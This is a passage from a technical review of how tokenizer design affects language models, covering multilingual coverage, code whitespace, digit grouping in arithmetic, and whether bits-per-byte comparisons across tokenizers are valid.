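To measure the effect of leaving a language out of a tokenizer's training data, Meister and colleagues trained four tokenizers that differed only in the languages they covered. One covered only English, and the others covered the 6 languages with the most text, the 21 with the most, and all 31. For each language, they subtracted the average BPB with the tokenizers that included it from the average with those that left it out. All four included English, so it needed a separate tokenizer.

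Leaving a language out of the tokenizer raised its bits per byte (BPB) in all 31 cases. Chinese had the largest penalty, 0.264, followed by Korean with 0.088. For an average Chinese sentence of 124 bytes, 0.264 is about 33 extra bits. Chinese was among the six languages with the most text, so it was left out of only the English-only tokenizer, and its penalty reflects the harshest of the four cases.

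Part of the penalty may come from the fixed token budget. For the typical language, the model trained on 82% as much text with a tokenizer that excluded the language as with the tokenizers that included it.

The following table shows the effect of several changes on the average of the 31 languages and on held-out text with the same mixture as the pretraining corpus. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.0012 for the 31-language average and 0.0004 for the held-out text.

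| Change to the tokenizer | 31-language average | Held-out training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English only | +0.0386 | +0.0332 |
| Trained on the top 6 languages | +0.0202 | +0.0003 |
| Trained on the top 21 languages | +0.0121 | +0.0006 |
| Unigram instead of BPE | +0.0323 | +0.0199 |
| SuperBPE instead of BPE | +0.0130 | +0.0105 |
| GPT-2's splitting rules instead of GPT-4o's | −0.0018 | −0.0003 |

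Training on English alone caused the largest increase of the 25 changes tested. It is the study's closest case to building a multilingual model on GPT-2's vocabulary, which also gave Ali and colleagues their lowest average score on five languages. The Unigram figure is less reliable because the software used to train those tokenizers performs worse than the original version.

The rows for the top 6 and top 21 languages show that developers can miss the harm from a narrow tokenizer corpus if they test only on a mixture that gives most languages little weight. Dropping 25 of the 31 languages from the tokenizer's corpus had no measurable effect on the held-out mixture, which is mostly English, Russian, mathematics and code. The harm appeared only when every language counted equally. Covering all 31 languages instead of 6 lowered BPB in 30 of them, with no measurable harm to English.

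### Giving small languages a larger share

Meister and colleagues found that giving a language more of the tokenizer's corpus can make its results worse. The original shares followed the amount of text available in each language. When they instead gave the 30 languages other than English equal shares, the average BPB of the 15 languages with the smallest original shares rose by between 0.003 and 0.018 for all five tokenizers they changed.

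They then reversed the order, giving the languages with the least pretraining text the largest shares of the tokenizer's corpus, and Tamil the largest of all. The new vocabulary encoded Tamil in 62% fewer tokens, but Tamil's BPB rose by 0.267 and Bengali's by 0.262. The average over all 31 languages rose by 0.0256. The models trained on about the same total amount of text as the original one, so a smaller training set does not explain the result.

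Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil and Bengali text to learn good vectors for the added tokens. Longer tokens occur in fewer contexts, and training made two to three passes over the data, so the model may have memorized those contexts instead of learning how the tokens are used in general.

To test the effect of repetition, they trained again on a larger collection in which no document appeared twice. Tamil's BPB still rose, but by 0.139, about half as much as before, and Bengali's rose by 0.100. The increase was no longer concentrated in the languages with the least text. The rank correlation between a language's share of the pretraining corpus and its change in BPB was −0.59 with repeated data and +0.34 (not statistically significant) without it.

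Repetition therefore explains about half of the increase for Tamil. Rare tokens explain little of the rest. Tokens the model had seen ten times or fewer made up only a small part of the Tamil text, and rare tokens more broadly could account for at most 13.6% of the increase. Chung and Kim's finding that large vocabularies raise the loss on rare words would suggest a larger effect. Even Tamil tokens that were in both vocabularies, and about equally common in training, took 1.61 times as many bits to predict with the new vocabulary. The experiments do not identify the cause.

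Training the tokenizer on languages that the model never trains on did not help either. For four tokenizers, Meister and colleagues replaced the 31-language training text with a sample from a much larger pool of languages. Average BPB rose by 0.20 to 0.42 on 183 languages outside the pretraining mixture, probably because the model had vocabulary entries for those languages but no text to learn them from. On the 31 languages in the mixture, the average rose slightly in three cases and fell slightly in one.

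They recommend starting with the same proportions in both corpora and testing any departure. A developer who borrows a vocabulary gets the proportions another company chose, and can match them only by changing the model's training data.

This advice is based on models of one size, 1.27 billion parameters, with one vocabulary size, about 128,000 entries. A larger vocabulary, such as GPT-4o's, might reduce the penalty for a language with a small share, or it might add more entries that the model has too little text to learn. Much larger models might also learn those entries better. When Meister and colleagues trained 11 of the models for about twice as many tokens, the ranking by average BPB hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The ranking was less stable for some individual languages, with the correlation falling to 0.64 for Finnish.

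## How does tokenizer choice affect code and numbers?

Code and numbers depend on details that matter little in prose. Python uses indentation to show which lines belong to a loop, and a digit's value depends on its distance from the end of the number. A reused tokenizer can handle both badly because its vocabulary lacks suitable entries or its pretokenization rules split the text in awkward places.

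### Indentation and symbols

*Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) splits one short Python program with several tokenizers. GPT-2's tokenizer produced 52 tokens and GPT-4's produced 40. The table shows how these two split a shortened version of the program's last two lines. A dot stands for a space and an arrow for a line break.

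| Line | GPT-2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| `for i in range(1000):` | `for` `·i` `·in` `·range` `(` `1000` `):` `↵` | `for` `·i` `·in` `·range` `(` `100` `0` `):↵` |
| `l.append(str(i))`, indented by four spaces | `·` `·` `·` `·l` `.` `append` `(` `str` `(` `i` `))` `↵` | `···` `·l` `.append` `(str` `(i` `))↵` |

Both tokenizers use eight tokens for the first line. For the second, GPT-2's tokenizer uses twelve and GPT-4's uses six. GPT-2's vocabulary has no entry for a short run of spaces, so each space becomes a separate token, except the last, which joins the following word. A line indented twelve spaces, inside three nested blocks, therefore has eleven tokens before its first word. GPT-4's vocabulary has entries for runs of spaces and for common combinations of symbols and words, such as ".append".

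Common pretokenization rules detach the last space from a longer run and join it to the next word. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) explains that they do this so that more words begin with a space, which lets the tokenizer use the same entry for a word after a run of spaces as in an ordinary sentence. The paper's own rules keep the run together, which suits code better.

To compare tokenizers on more text, Dagan and colleagues divided each one's token count by that of the first Llama tokenizer:

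relative length = tokens with this tokenizer ÷ tokens with Llama's tokenizer

They averaged the results over 30 programming languages for code, and over web pages and Wikipedia for English. Lower is better:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 32,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CodeGen (GPT-2's, extended) | 50,000 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| StarCoder | 49,000 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
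| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| InCoder | 50,000 | 0.74 | 1.02 |

InCoder's developers trained their tokenizer on source code. It has about as many entries as GPT-2's but needs 38% fewer tokens for code and 19% more for English.

### Codex's whitespace tokens

OpenAI trained Codex, its early programming model, starting from GPT-3, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), whitespace was the largest source of wasted tokens when encoding code with this vocabulary. OpenAI kept the vocabulary and added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which let it represent code in about 30% fewer tokens. The same context therefore holds about 1.4 times as much code.

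CodeGen's tokenizer also extends GPT-2's vocabulary. In Dagan and colleagues' comparison, which covers many programming languages that use less indentation than Python, it needs about 20% fewer tokens for code than GPT-2's tokenizer and the same number for English. But GPT-4's tokenizer needs about 20% fewer tokens for code than CodeGen's, so whitespace accounts for only part of GPT-2's inefficiency on code.

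EleutherAI's 10% saving over GPT-2's tokenizer on the Pile also came partly from whitespace. *GPT-NeoX-20B* puts the saving at 5% without the whitespace tokens.

Altıntaş and colleagues describe four ways tokenizers treat whitespace. Some learn tokens for runs of spaces from their corpus. Others, like Codex's, use a list of such tokens that the developer wrote by hand. A third kind gives every space its own token. These three preserve the text, but the fourth replaces each run of spaces with a single space, which destroys Python's indentation.

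*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, compares four tokenizers on 540 code files in 18 programming languages. After encoding and decoding, BERTurk's tokenizer reproduced none of the text exactly and TabiBERT's reproduced 49%. The MoganBert tokenizer, which preserves indentation and learned 11 tokens for runs of 3 to 16 spaces, reproduced all of it. It also used fewer tokens than the others, even though it preserved the spaces.

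Whitespace tokens can also cause harm in distillation. Some newer methods let a student learn from a teacher with a different vocabulary by comparing the two models' probabilities for the same bytes. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports that one student's programs improved at first, but then the share that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%. The student's mathematics did not suffer. Its programs were still valid code, but 84% had wrongly indented blocks.

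The collapse came from positions where the next token was all whitespace. If the teacher's tokenizer encodes eight spaces as one token and the student's uses two tokens of four, the teacher's probabilities partly reflect how its tokenizer splits spaces, but the student learned from them as if they showed how far to indent. Excluding these positions, about 3.5% of those the two models shared in code, prevented the collapse.

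### Changing the tokenizer of a code model

Meta built its programming model Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, and kept the tokenizer. Dagan and colleagues tested the effect of switching tokenizers at that stage. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on general text with Llama's tokenizer, then gave copies of it new 32,000-entry tokenizers fitted to a mixture of 70% code and 30% English. They trained each copy on 500 billion tokens, mostly of code.

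The new tokenizers differed in their pretokenization rules. One used GPT-4's rules, and another, called Punct, separated symbols from words more strictly, so ".append" could not become one token. A third had no rules and could merge anything. The scores below are the percentages of attempts that passed all tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems.

| Tokenizer | Relative length on code | HumanEval | MBPP |
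|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's, unchanged | 1.00 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| Punct | 0.86 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4's rules | 0.81 | 20.5 | 27.2 |
| No rules | 0.69 | 18.0 | 24.5 |

Switching to GPT-4's rules reduced the token count by 19% with almost no change in the scores. Removing the rules reduced it by 31% but lowered both scores. Each row is a single training run, so differences of less than a point mean little, but the version without rules also came last when Dagan and colleagues started from a model already trained on code.

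The tokenizer without rules also learned tokens that run across line breaks, and a HumanEval prompt can end in the middle of such a token. The model then has to continue from a split that rarely occurred in training. Dagan and colleagues addressed this with "token healing", which removes the last few tokens of the prompt and lets the model generate that text again, possibly with different tokens. A model using this tokenizer solved 18.8% of HumanEval with token healing and 0.1% without it. Token healing made almost no difference with Llama's tokenizer or GPT-4's rules.

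They repeated the switch with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a vocabulary of 80,000 entries. With GPT-4's rules, the model scored 30.8% on HumanEval and 42.6% on MBPP, compared with 32.1% and 41.9% for Code Llama, and it needed 25% fewer tokens for code. Using fewer tokens speeds up generation and fits more code into the context window. A larger vocabulary makes each step slightly slower, but each token saved avoids more computation in a larger model, so the vocabulary size that gave the fastest generation grew with model size. Vocabulary size had no visible effect on the smaller model's HumanEval score, which stayed between 20.5% and 20.8% with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries.

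Switching tokenizers helped only with enough further training. After 5 billion tokens, the model with the Punct tokenizer was far behind the one that had kept Llama's, but after 50 billion the gap had almost closed. Dagan and colleagues normally initialized the new tokens' vectors from the old ones. Without this step, a model scored 18.4% on HumanEval instead of 20.5%, even after 500 billion tokens.

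Training only the vocabulary's vectors, with the rest of the network fixed, lowered the HumanEval score from 22.2% to 21.3% when done for the first 100 billion tokens and to 17.8% when done for all 500 billion. Liquid AI had good results from a similar first stage, but it kept its old entries and only had to teach the model the new ones. Dagan and colleagues tested only programming, so their threshold of 50 billion tokens is not evidence of how a switch affects a model's other abilities.

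A vocabulary fitted to code has its own kind of under-trained tokens. StarCoder2's developers built a compact vocabulary for code, and *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of the model's under-trained tokens came from variable names and their parts. Large repositories repeat such names often enough for BPE to merge them. The paper also examined CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, and found that most of their under-trained tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

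### Grammar and line breaks

A compiler splits code into tokens by the grammar of the programming language. As *TokDrift* (2025) explains, a compiler always reads "x+1" as a name, an operator and a number, with or without spaces around the plus sign. A language model's tokenizer instead splits code based on how often character sequences occur, so "(str" can be one token although it joins a bracket to a name, and extra spaces can change the split.

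There is only weak evidence that following the grammar more closely helps. Punct's small lead over GPT-4's rules at 1.5 billion parameters did not reappear at seven billion. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained 24 models of 1.27 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 billion tokens, half mathematics and half code, changing only the tokenizer. Among 20 of them, models whose token boundaries matched the grammar more often tended to score higher on MBPP, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation fell to 0.26, which could be chance, after Meister controlled for how many tokens contained a line break.

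Line breaks appear to matter more in these models. Some rules, including GPT-4's, let a tokenizer join punctuation to the line break after it, as in the "):↵" above. Models whose tokenizers had such tokens solved 7.5% of MBPP problems on average, compared with 22.6% for models without them. Retraining with a new seed moved MBPP scores by about 6.4 points (one standard deviation), so the 15-point gap between the group averages is unlikely to be chance.

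The difference in MBPP scores probably comes from how the models handle that benchmark's format rather than from general programming ability, because all 24 models scored between 13.4% and 17.7% on HumanEval. Two of them solved no MBPP problems but 13% to 14% of HumanEval's. Dagan and colleagues' models, which had far more training, showed little of this difference. The one with GPT-4's rules scored less than a point below the one with Llama's tokenizer, which keeps line breaks separate.

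### Four ways to split a number

Developers have handled numbers in several ways. The table shows what happens to 8302080 under each:

| Scheme | Tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Qwen, Gemma 2 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 830, 208, 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, gpt-oss |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 8, 302, 080 | Trinity Large |
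| Whatever BPE learned | irregular | GPT-2, GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |

Digit groups learned from data are the least regular. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for 710 but none for 711, so two numbers of the same length can split differently. Giving each digit its own token avoids this but uses up to three times as many tokens as groups of three. Left-to-right grouping comes from a pretokenization rule that takes up to three digits at a time. Llama 3.1, for example, splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0 (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025).

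Groups from the left cause trouble in arithmetic because a token's place value depends on how many digits come after it. Singh and Strouse use this addition:

| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Splitting 8302080 and 3529456 into three-digit groups from the right aligns their tokens by place value. To add the two numbers, a model can then compute 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Each token of the answer comes from the two tokens above it, plus any carry.

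Consider 830208 + 352945 = 1183153, with each number split into three-digit tokens from the left. The numbers being added become 830|208 and 352|945, while the answer becomes 118|315|3. The sum of 830 and 352, plus the carry from 208 + 945, is 1183. Only 118 fits in the answer's first token, so the remaining 3 goes into the second token with the 15 from 208 + 945 = 1153. The last 3 of 1153 becomes the third token. The answer's tokens don't line up with those above because it has one more digit than the numbers being added.

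### Singh and Strouse's experiments

Singh and Strouse tested this on OpenAI's 2023 models. They could send the models only text, not tokens, so they forced right-to-left grouping by writing numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080. The tokenizer has no token that mixes digits with commas, so it splits the number at each comma. They used 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers and showed the models up to eight worked examples first.

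GPT-3.5 answered 75.6% of addition problems correctly without commas in the numbers and 97.8% with them, while GPT-4 answered 84.4% and 98.9%. Familiarity with commas in large numbers does not seem to explain the gain, because a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash sign worked about as well. The extra tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers, do not seem to explain it either. The model did not improve when Singh and Strouse used separators to group digits from the left, or added spaces around the plus and equals signs.

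They then ran 1,300 additions on GPT-3.5, with 100 for each possible combination of lengths. When the answer was longer than both numbers, as in the example, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. In the wrong answers, the first three digits were always right, and the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token, was always wrong when the answer had the correct length. In the example, that digit is the 3 that spilled over from the first group. The number of carries made no difference.

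GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 problems right when the answer had as many digits as the longer input number. In two thirds of these problems, the two inputs had different lengths, so left-to-right grouping misaligned their digits. GPT-3.5 still got most of those right. Its accuracy dropped when the answer's digit groups lined up with those of neither input.

When the worked examples showed the model how to rewrite the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 depended less on grouping than the March version, but the dependence increased again in the later GPT-4 Turbo. Assuming GPT-4 Turbo was the smaller model, Singh and Strouse took this as a sign that larger models overcome the effect better.

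### Grouping in questions and answers

These experiments could not change how OpenAI had trained its models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models from scratch on additions such as 347 + 231 = 578. They wrote the digits in reverse order so that carries run in the same direction as the model writes. They made each number either one token or three, choosing separately for the question and the answer.

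They argue that the answer's tokens matter most, because they determine what the model must work out at each step. A model that writes single digits has to choose among ten possibilities three times, and learns from each digit whether it was right. A model that writes 578 as one token has to choose among a thousand at once, and a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. These are the accuracies of the five best versions of each kind of model:

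| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the question's tokens hardly matter, since models that shared an answer format had similar training curves. But models that wrote one-token answers were far more accurate when the question came in single digits, so the question's format made a difference too. Singh and Strouse's finding that GPT-3.5 needed to see the question regrouped suggests the same.

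A digit-grouping rule that helps one design can harm another. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1 8B that reads numbers from the model's tokens. The calculator worked well with digits grouped from the left, but a version with digits grouped from the right often failed to train.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for grouping digits from the right. Arcee's first rule for this took minutes to process a single document containing a very long string of digits. The company replaced it with three simpler steps, the first of which limits each run to 510 digits.

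It is unclear whether right-to-left grouping improves performance on mathematics more broadly. In *TokEval*, two models with this rule scored 23.4% and 22.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while their counterparts with left-to-right grouping scored 19.8% and 20.8%. But two models that both split numbers into single digits, and whose rules differed only in how they treated apostrophes, scored 17.7% and 21.2%. Chance can therefore produce a gap as large as the apparent benefit. School problems also tend to use short numbers, and the direction of grouping makes no difference to numbers of three digits or fewer.

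### Reasoning models and calculators

The direct evidence on digit grouping does not extend to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and may be able to call a calculator. Baeumel and colleagues note that their experiment does not cover training that rewards whole solutions, or models that write down intermediate results.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models did very well on plain addition with or without reasoning, but very poorly on multiplication and division without long reasoning. Long reasoning improved the results but took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) measured an average of 2,702 tokens per attempt at ordinary addition, over a range of number lengths, and 7,391 for multiplication in base 7. OpenAI's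 gpt-oss-120b, which has tokens for up to three digits, needed only 115 tokens to add single digits.

Neither study compared tokenizers, so they don't show how much of this effort goes into overcoming awkward digit groups. A reasoning model can rewrite a number in a more convenient form, as GPT-3.5 did when given examples of how to do it, so grouping probably now affects the length of the working more than the final answer. A separate calculator receives text rather than tokens, so grouping can affect its result only if the model miscopies a digit.

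### What comes from the corpus and what from the rules

Copying a tokenizer usually means copying both its vocabulary and its pretokenization rules, and the two cause different problems. GPT-2 used too many tokens for indentation because its vocabulary lacked suitable entries for runs of spaces. Its pretokenization rules already allowed several spaces to form one token, so OpenAI could fix most of the problem for Codex by adding entries.

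A tokenizer can also lack characters because its training corpus lacked them. Three tokenizers in *TokEval*, like T5's, had no curly braces. Meister had trained them on English alone, and the software included only the 224 of 256 byte values that occurred in that text. The tokenizers silently deleted the other 32. Their models had some of the lowest BPB on code, between 0.365 and 0.372, because the evaluation didn't score the deleted characters. When Meister rebuilt one tokenizer with all 256 values, its model's BPB rose from 0.371 to 0.399.

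That corrected figure shows how much a prose vocabulary hurts performance on code. With the same rules, a tokenizer trained on a mixture of English, other languages, mathematics and code reached 0.377. One trained on half English and half code reached 0.381, so more code in the corpus brought no further gain. On HumanEval, which tests finished programs, the three scored 15.2%, 16.5% and 15.9%, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Schaeffer and Koyejo report that BPB correlates only weakly with programming scores, at −0.28 for HumanEval and −0.22 for MBPP.

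The rules determine which tokens a corpus can produce. Dagan and colleagues' new tokenizers were the same size and learned from the same text, but their relative length on code ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 depending on the rules. Changing the mix of text in the corpus moved the relative length by only five or six percentage points for any one kind of text. Rules also determine whether a tokenizer joins punctuation to line breaks and in which direction it groups digits.

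A rule for grouping digits allows multi-digit tokens, but the tokenizer may not learn them. Meister trained two tokenizers with the Unigram method, one with a rule that groups digits in threes from the left and the other from the right. Both learned only single-digit tokens, so they split every number the same way despite their different rules.

A tokenizer's splitting rules are easier to change than its vocabulary, as long as the vocabulary has the entries that the new rules need. GPT-4's vocabulary has all 1,110 strings of one, two or three digits, so a developer who reuses it can switch to grouping digits in threes from the right before pretraining without adding digit entries or leaving any unused. Switching to single digits instead leaves 1,100 of them unused, as happened in StableLM 2.

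## Can the losses of models with different tokenizers be compared?

Consider a text of 1,000 bytes and two models, each with its own tokenizer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Per-token loss | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total loss | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| BPB | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A has lower per-token loss and perplexity, but model B has lower BPB. Model B predicts the text better because its total loss is 20 nats lower, which means it gives the whole text a probability e²⁰, or about 485 million, times higher than model A does. Model A's per-token loss is lower only because its tokenizer splits the text into more tokens, so its larger total loss is averaged over more of them.

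Splitting words into more tokens can lower the average loss per token without improving any prediction. Suppose one model has a single token for "lowest" and gives it a probability of 1 in 100, for a loss of 4.6 nats. Another model splits the word into "low" and "est", and gives "low" a probability of 1 in 20 and "est" after it a probability of 1 in 5. The word still has a probability of 1 in 100 and a total loss of 4.6 nats, but the average loss per token is 2.3 nats.

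Models that share a tokenizer split a text into the same number of tokens, so per-token loss and BPB always rank them the same way. The Apertus team could therefore compare its training recipe with OLMo 2's by per-token loss. When tokenizers differ, the total loss has to be divided by a unit that depends only on the text. Claude Shannon, for example, measured the entropy of English per letter in 1951. Sabrina Mielke wrote in a 2019 blog post that losses are comparable across tokenizers if the denominator doesn't depend on how the text is split, and bytes meet that condition.

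Many researchers go further and call BPB independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight works that make this or a similar claim, and argue that the claim is wrong.

### Models that have learned nothing

Their test uses models with no training at all. A newly initialized network gives nearly the same probability to every token, at least with the initialization methods now common for large models. With a vocabulary of V entries, each token therefore has a probability of 1/V and costs log₂ V bits, whatever the text says. The formula for BPB becomes

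BPB of an untrained model = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but usually reduces the number of tokens. If the two effects cancelled, all untrained models would have the same BPB. To test this, Schaeffer and Koyejo trained one BPE tokenizer with 1,048,576 entries on 10 gigabytes of educational English web pages. BPE adds entries in a fixed order, so they could count the tokens in about a gigabyte of held-out text at every vocabulary size up to that limit.

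The lowest BPB was 3.24, at 24,114 entries, and the largest vocabulary gave 3.93. Between those two sizes, the cost of a token rose by 37%, from 14.6 bits to 20, while the number of tokens fell by only 12%. More generally, moving from V₁ to a larger V₂ lowers an untrained model's BPB only if

tokens with V₂ ÷ tokens with V₁ < log V₁ ÷ log V₂

Going from 32,000 entries to 128,000, for example, the token count would have to fall by more than about 12%.

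The best size also depends on the text. These are the results for six corpora, each with its own tokenizer:

| Corpus | Vocabulary with the lowest BPB | Lowest BPB | BPB at the largest vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| Code | 8,271 | 4.25 | 5.37 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Chinese | none found | 3.21 | 3.21 |

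The largest vocabulary was 262,144 for Hindi and 1,048,576 for the others. The tokenizer's algorithm also affects BPB. At a vocabulary size of 200,000, an untrained model's BPB on English is 0.88 lower with the published SuperBPE tokenizer than with the matching ordinary BPE tokenizer.

Untrained models with different BPE tokenizers can differ in bits per byte because BPE is fitted to a corpus before the network is trained. With GPT-2's 50,257-entry vocabulary, an untrained model's loss is 15.6 bits per token. If "return" is a single token, its loss is 15.6 bits, compared with 48 bits as six separate bytes. A rare string such as "qzxv" might need four tokens, or 62 bits, compared with 32 bits as separate bytes. The vocabulary in effect gives higher probability to strings that were common in the tokenizer's training corpus. A tokenizer that cut text into fixed blocks of k bytes would not favor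 any strings. It would need 256ᵏ entries, and every untrained model using it would score 8 bits per byte, whatever the value of k.

A developer who reuses a vocabulary also inherits its assumptions about which strings are common, which come from the text it was built on. If "return" was rare in that text, it may be split into several tokens, and an untrained model starts with higher bits per byte (BPB) on code than it would with a vocabulary fitted to code.

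The size of this head start is a poor guide to how models rank after training. Before training, SuperBPE's BPB was 0.88 lower than BPE's, but in the trained models of Meister and colleagues, SuperBPE raised BPB on held-out text by about 0.01. That study used different vocabularies and a different corpus, so the two numbers are not a direct before-and-after comparison. Still, the second difference is almost a hundred times smaller and in the opposite direction, which suggests that training removes most of the initial gap.

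### Three properties that no metric can combine

Schaeffer and Koyejo then ask whether a better metric could pass their test. They want it to have three properties:

- **Truth scores best.** With the tokenizer fixed, a model that gives every text its true probability gets a better expected score than any other model.
- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models assign identical probabilities to all texts, they receive identical scores, even when their tokenizers divide those texts differently.
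- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score with every tokenizer.

They prove that no metric can have all three, and a tiny language shows why. Suppose that every text has two letters and that the only letters are "a" and "b". One tokenizer has the entries "a" and "b". A pair tokenizer also has "ab", and uses it whenever it can. An untrained model with the letter tokenizer gives all four texts the same probability. With the pair tokenizer, it gives the single token "ab" a probability of 1/3 and the two-token texts 1/9 each. The rest goes to token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce for a two-letter text. Rescaling the four probabilities so that they add up to one gives:

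| Text | Letter tokenizer | Pair tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| ab | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| ba | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| bb | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Now suppose that the four texts are equally common, so the untrained letter model happens to be exactly right. A developer could also train a model with the letter tokenizer to copy the pair model's predictions. The copy would give "a" a probability of 2/3 as the first letter and "b" a probability of 3/4 after an "a", so "ab" would have a probability of 1/2.

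The proof compares the scores of these three models. The untrained letter model beats the copy because both use the same tokenizer and the letter model predicts the true distribution, which gives the best expected score. The copy scores the same as the untrained pair model because the two make the same predictions. The untrained letter model therefore beats the untrained pair model, so untrained models with different tokenizers do not necessarily tie.

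When all four texts are equally common, the letter model needs an average of 2 bits per text and the pair model needs 2.19. If half of all texts were "ab" and the other three were equally common, the pair model would need 1.79 bits and the letter model would still need 2.

The same argument works for any two lossless tokenizers whose untrained models make different predictions. It assumes that some model can copy any set of predictions. A network of limited size may be unable to, so the theorem is about metrics meant to work for all possible models.

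| Metric | Truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss | yes | no | no |
| BPB | yes | yes | no |
| BPB minus the untrained model's BPB | yes | no | yes |

Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that choosing a metric means choosing which question to answer. Bits per byte (BPB) shows which combination of model and tokenizer encodes a text in fewer bits. Subtracting each model's untrained score shows how much training changed its score.

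The second question can have odd answers. Suppose that two trained models, one with BPE and one with SuperBPE, gave every English text exactly the same probability. Subtraction would put the BPE model 0.88 bits per byte ahead, because its loss was higher before training. That difference might interest a researcher studying how networks learn, but not a developer choosing between the two finished models. Of the three properties, the tie between untrained models is the easiest for that developer to give up.

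### Unigram-normalized loss

One published metric subtracts a slightly better baseline. A unigram model predicts every token from its overall frequency and ignores the context, so it always gives "the" the same probability. Unigram-normalized loss is the model's per-token loss minus that of the unigram model for the same tokenizer:

unigram-normalized loss = per-token loss of the model − per-token loss of the unigram model

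The values are negative for any useful model, and lower is better. Roh and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020, and Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to estimate the best vocabulary size for a model of a given size. Both papers describe the measure as unaffected or nearly unaffected by the vocabulary.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the metric can be rewritten, with both losses in nats per byte, as

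unigram-normalized loss = (bytes ÷ tokens) × (model's loss per byte − unigram model's loss per byte)

The first factor depends on the tokenizer in the same way as the denominator of per-token loss. Suppose the unigram loss on the 1,000-byte text is 7.0 nats per token with model A's tokenizer and 7.2 with model B's. Model A then scores 2.0 − 7.0 = −5.0 and model B scores 2.4 − 7.2 = −4.8. Model A again has the better (lower) score, although model B encodes the text in fewer bits.

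Tao and colleagues supported the metric by reporting its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, which on a single text is BPB multiplied by a constant. Their 56 results came from models with between 33 million and 1.13 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Larger models have lower losses by either measure, and this alone produces a high correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the two metrics agree on the effect of vocabulary size, which Tao and colleagues needed to know.

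To separate the two, Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published chart and grouped them by model size. The correlation within a group ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When they subtracted each group's average from its points and pooled the results, the correlation was 0.057.

The best vocabulary size also differs between the two metrics. Unigram-normalized loss was lowest with 10,240 to 48,128 entries, depending on model size. For every model size, bits per character was lowest with 96,256 entries, the largest vocabulary tested, so its optimum could be larger.

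The vocabulary size recommended using unigram-normalized loss is also not robust. Tao and colleagues predicted an optimum of about 35,000 entries for a model with 2.87 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a units error in the released code, which looked up the number of tokens per character for a vocabulary one thousandth of the intended size. With the actual token counts, the optimum fell to about 20,000, but formulas with optima anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000 fitted the results almost equally well.

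### What bits per byte measures

BPB is still a valid way to compare how many bits each model and its tokenizer together need to encode a given text. In the opening example, an ideal compressor would store the text in about 87 bytes with model B (0.69 BPB) and 90 with model A (0.72 BPB). The untrained-model test does not affect that conclusion.

But a lower BPB does not show that the network itself is better, because BPB depends on both the network and the tokenizer, and the two models may have trained on different amounts of text. Nor does a lower BPB guarantee higher benchmark scores.

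Earlier researchers had noticed some of these limits. *Paloma*, a 2024 benchmark for comparing language model losses, reports BPB but warns that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for different vocabularies, and recommends a shared vocabulary where possible. In work on language models as compressors published the same year, Delétang and colleagues expected the smaller number of tokens and the larger vocabulary to balance out, but found that their models' compression changed with the vocabulary.

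### One text, many token sequences

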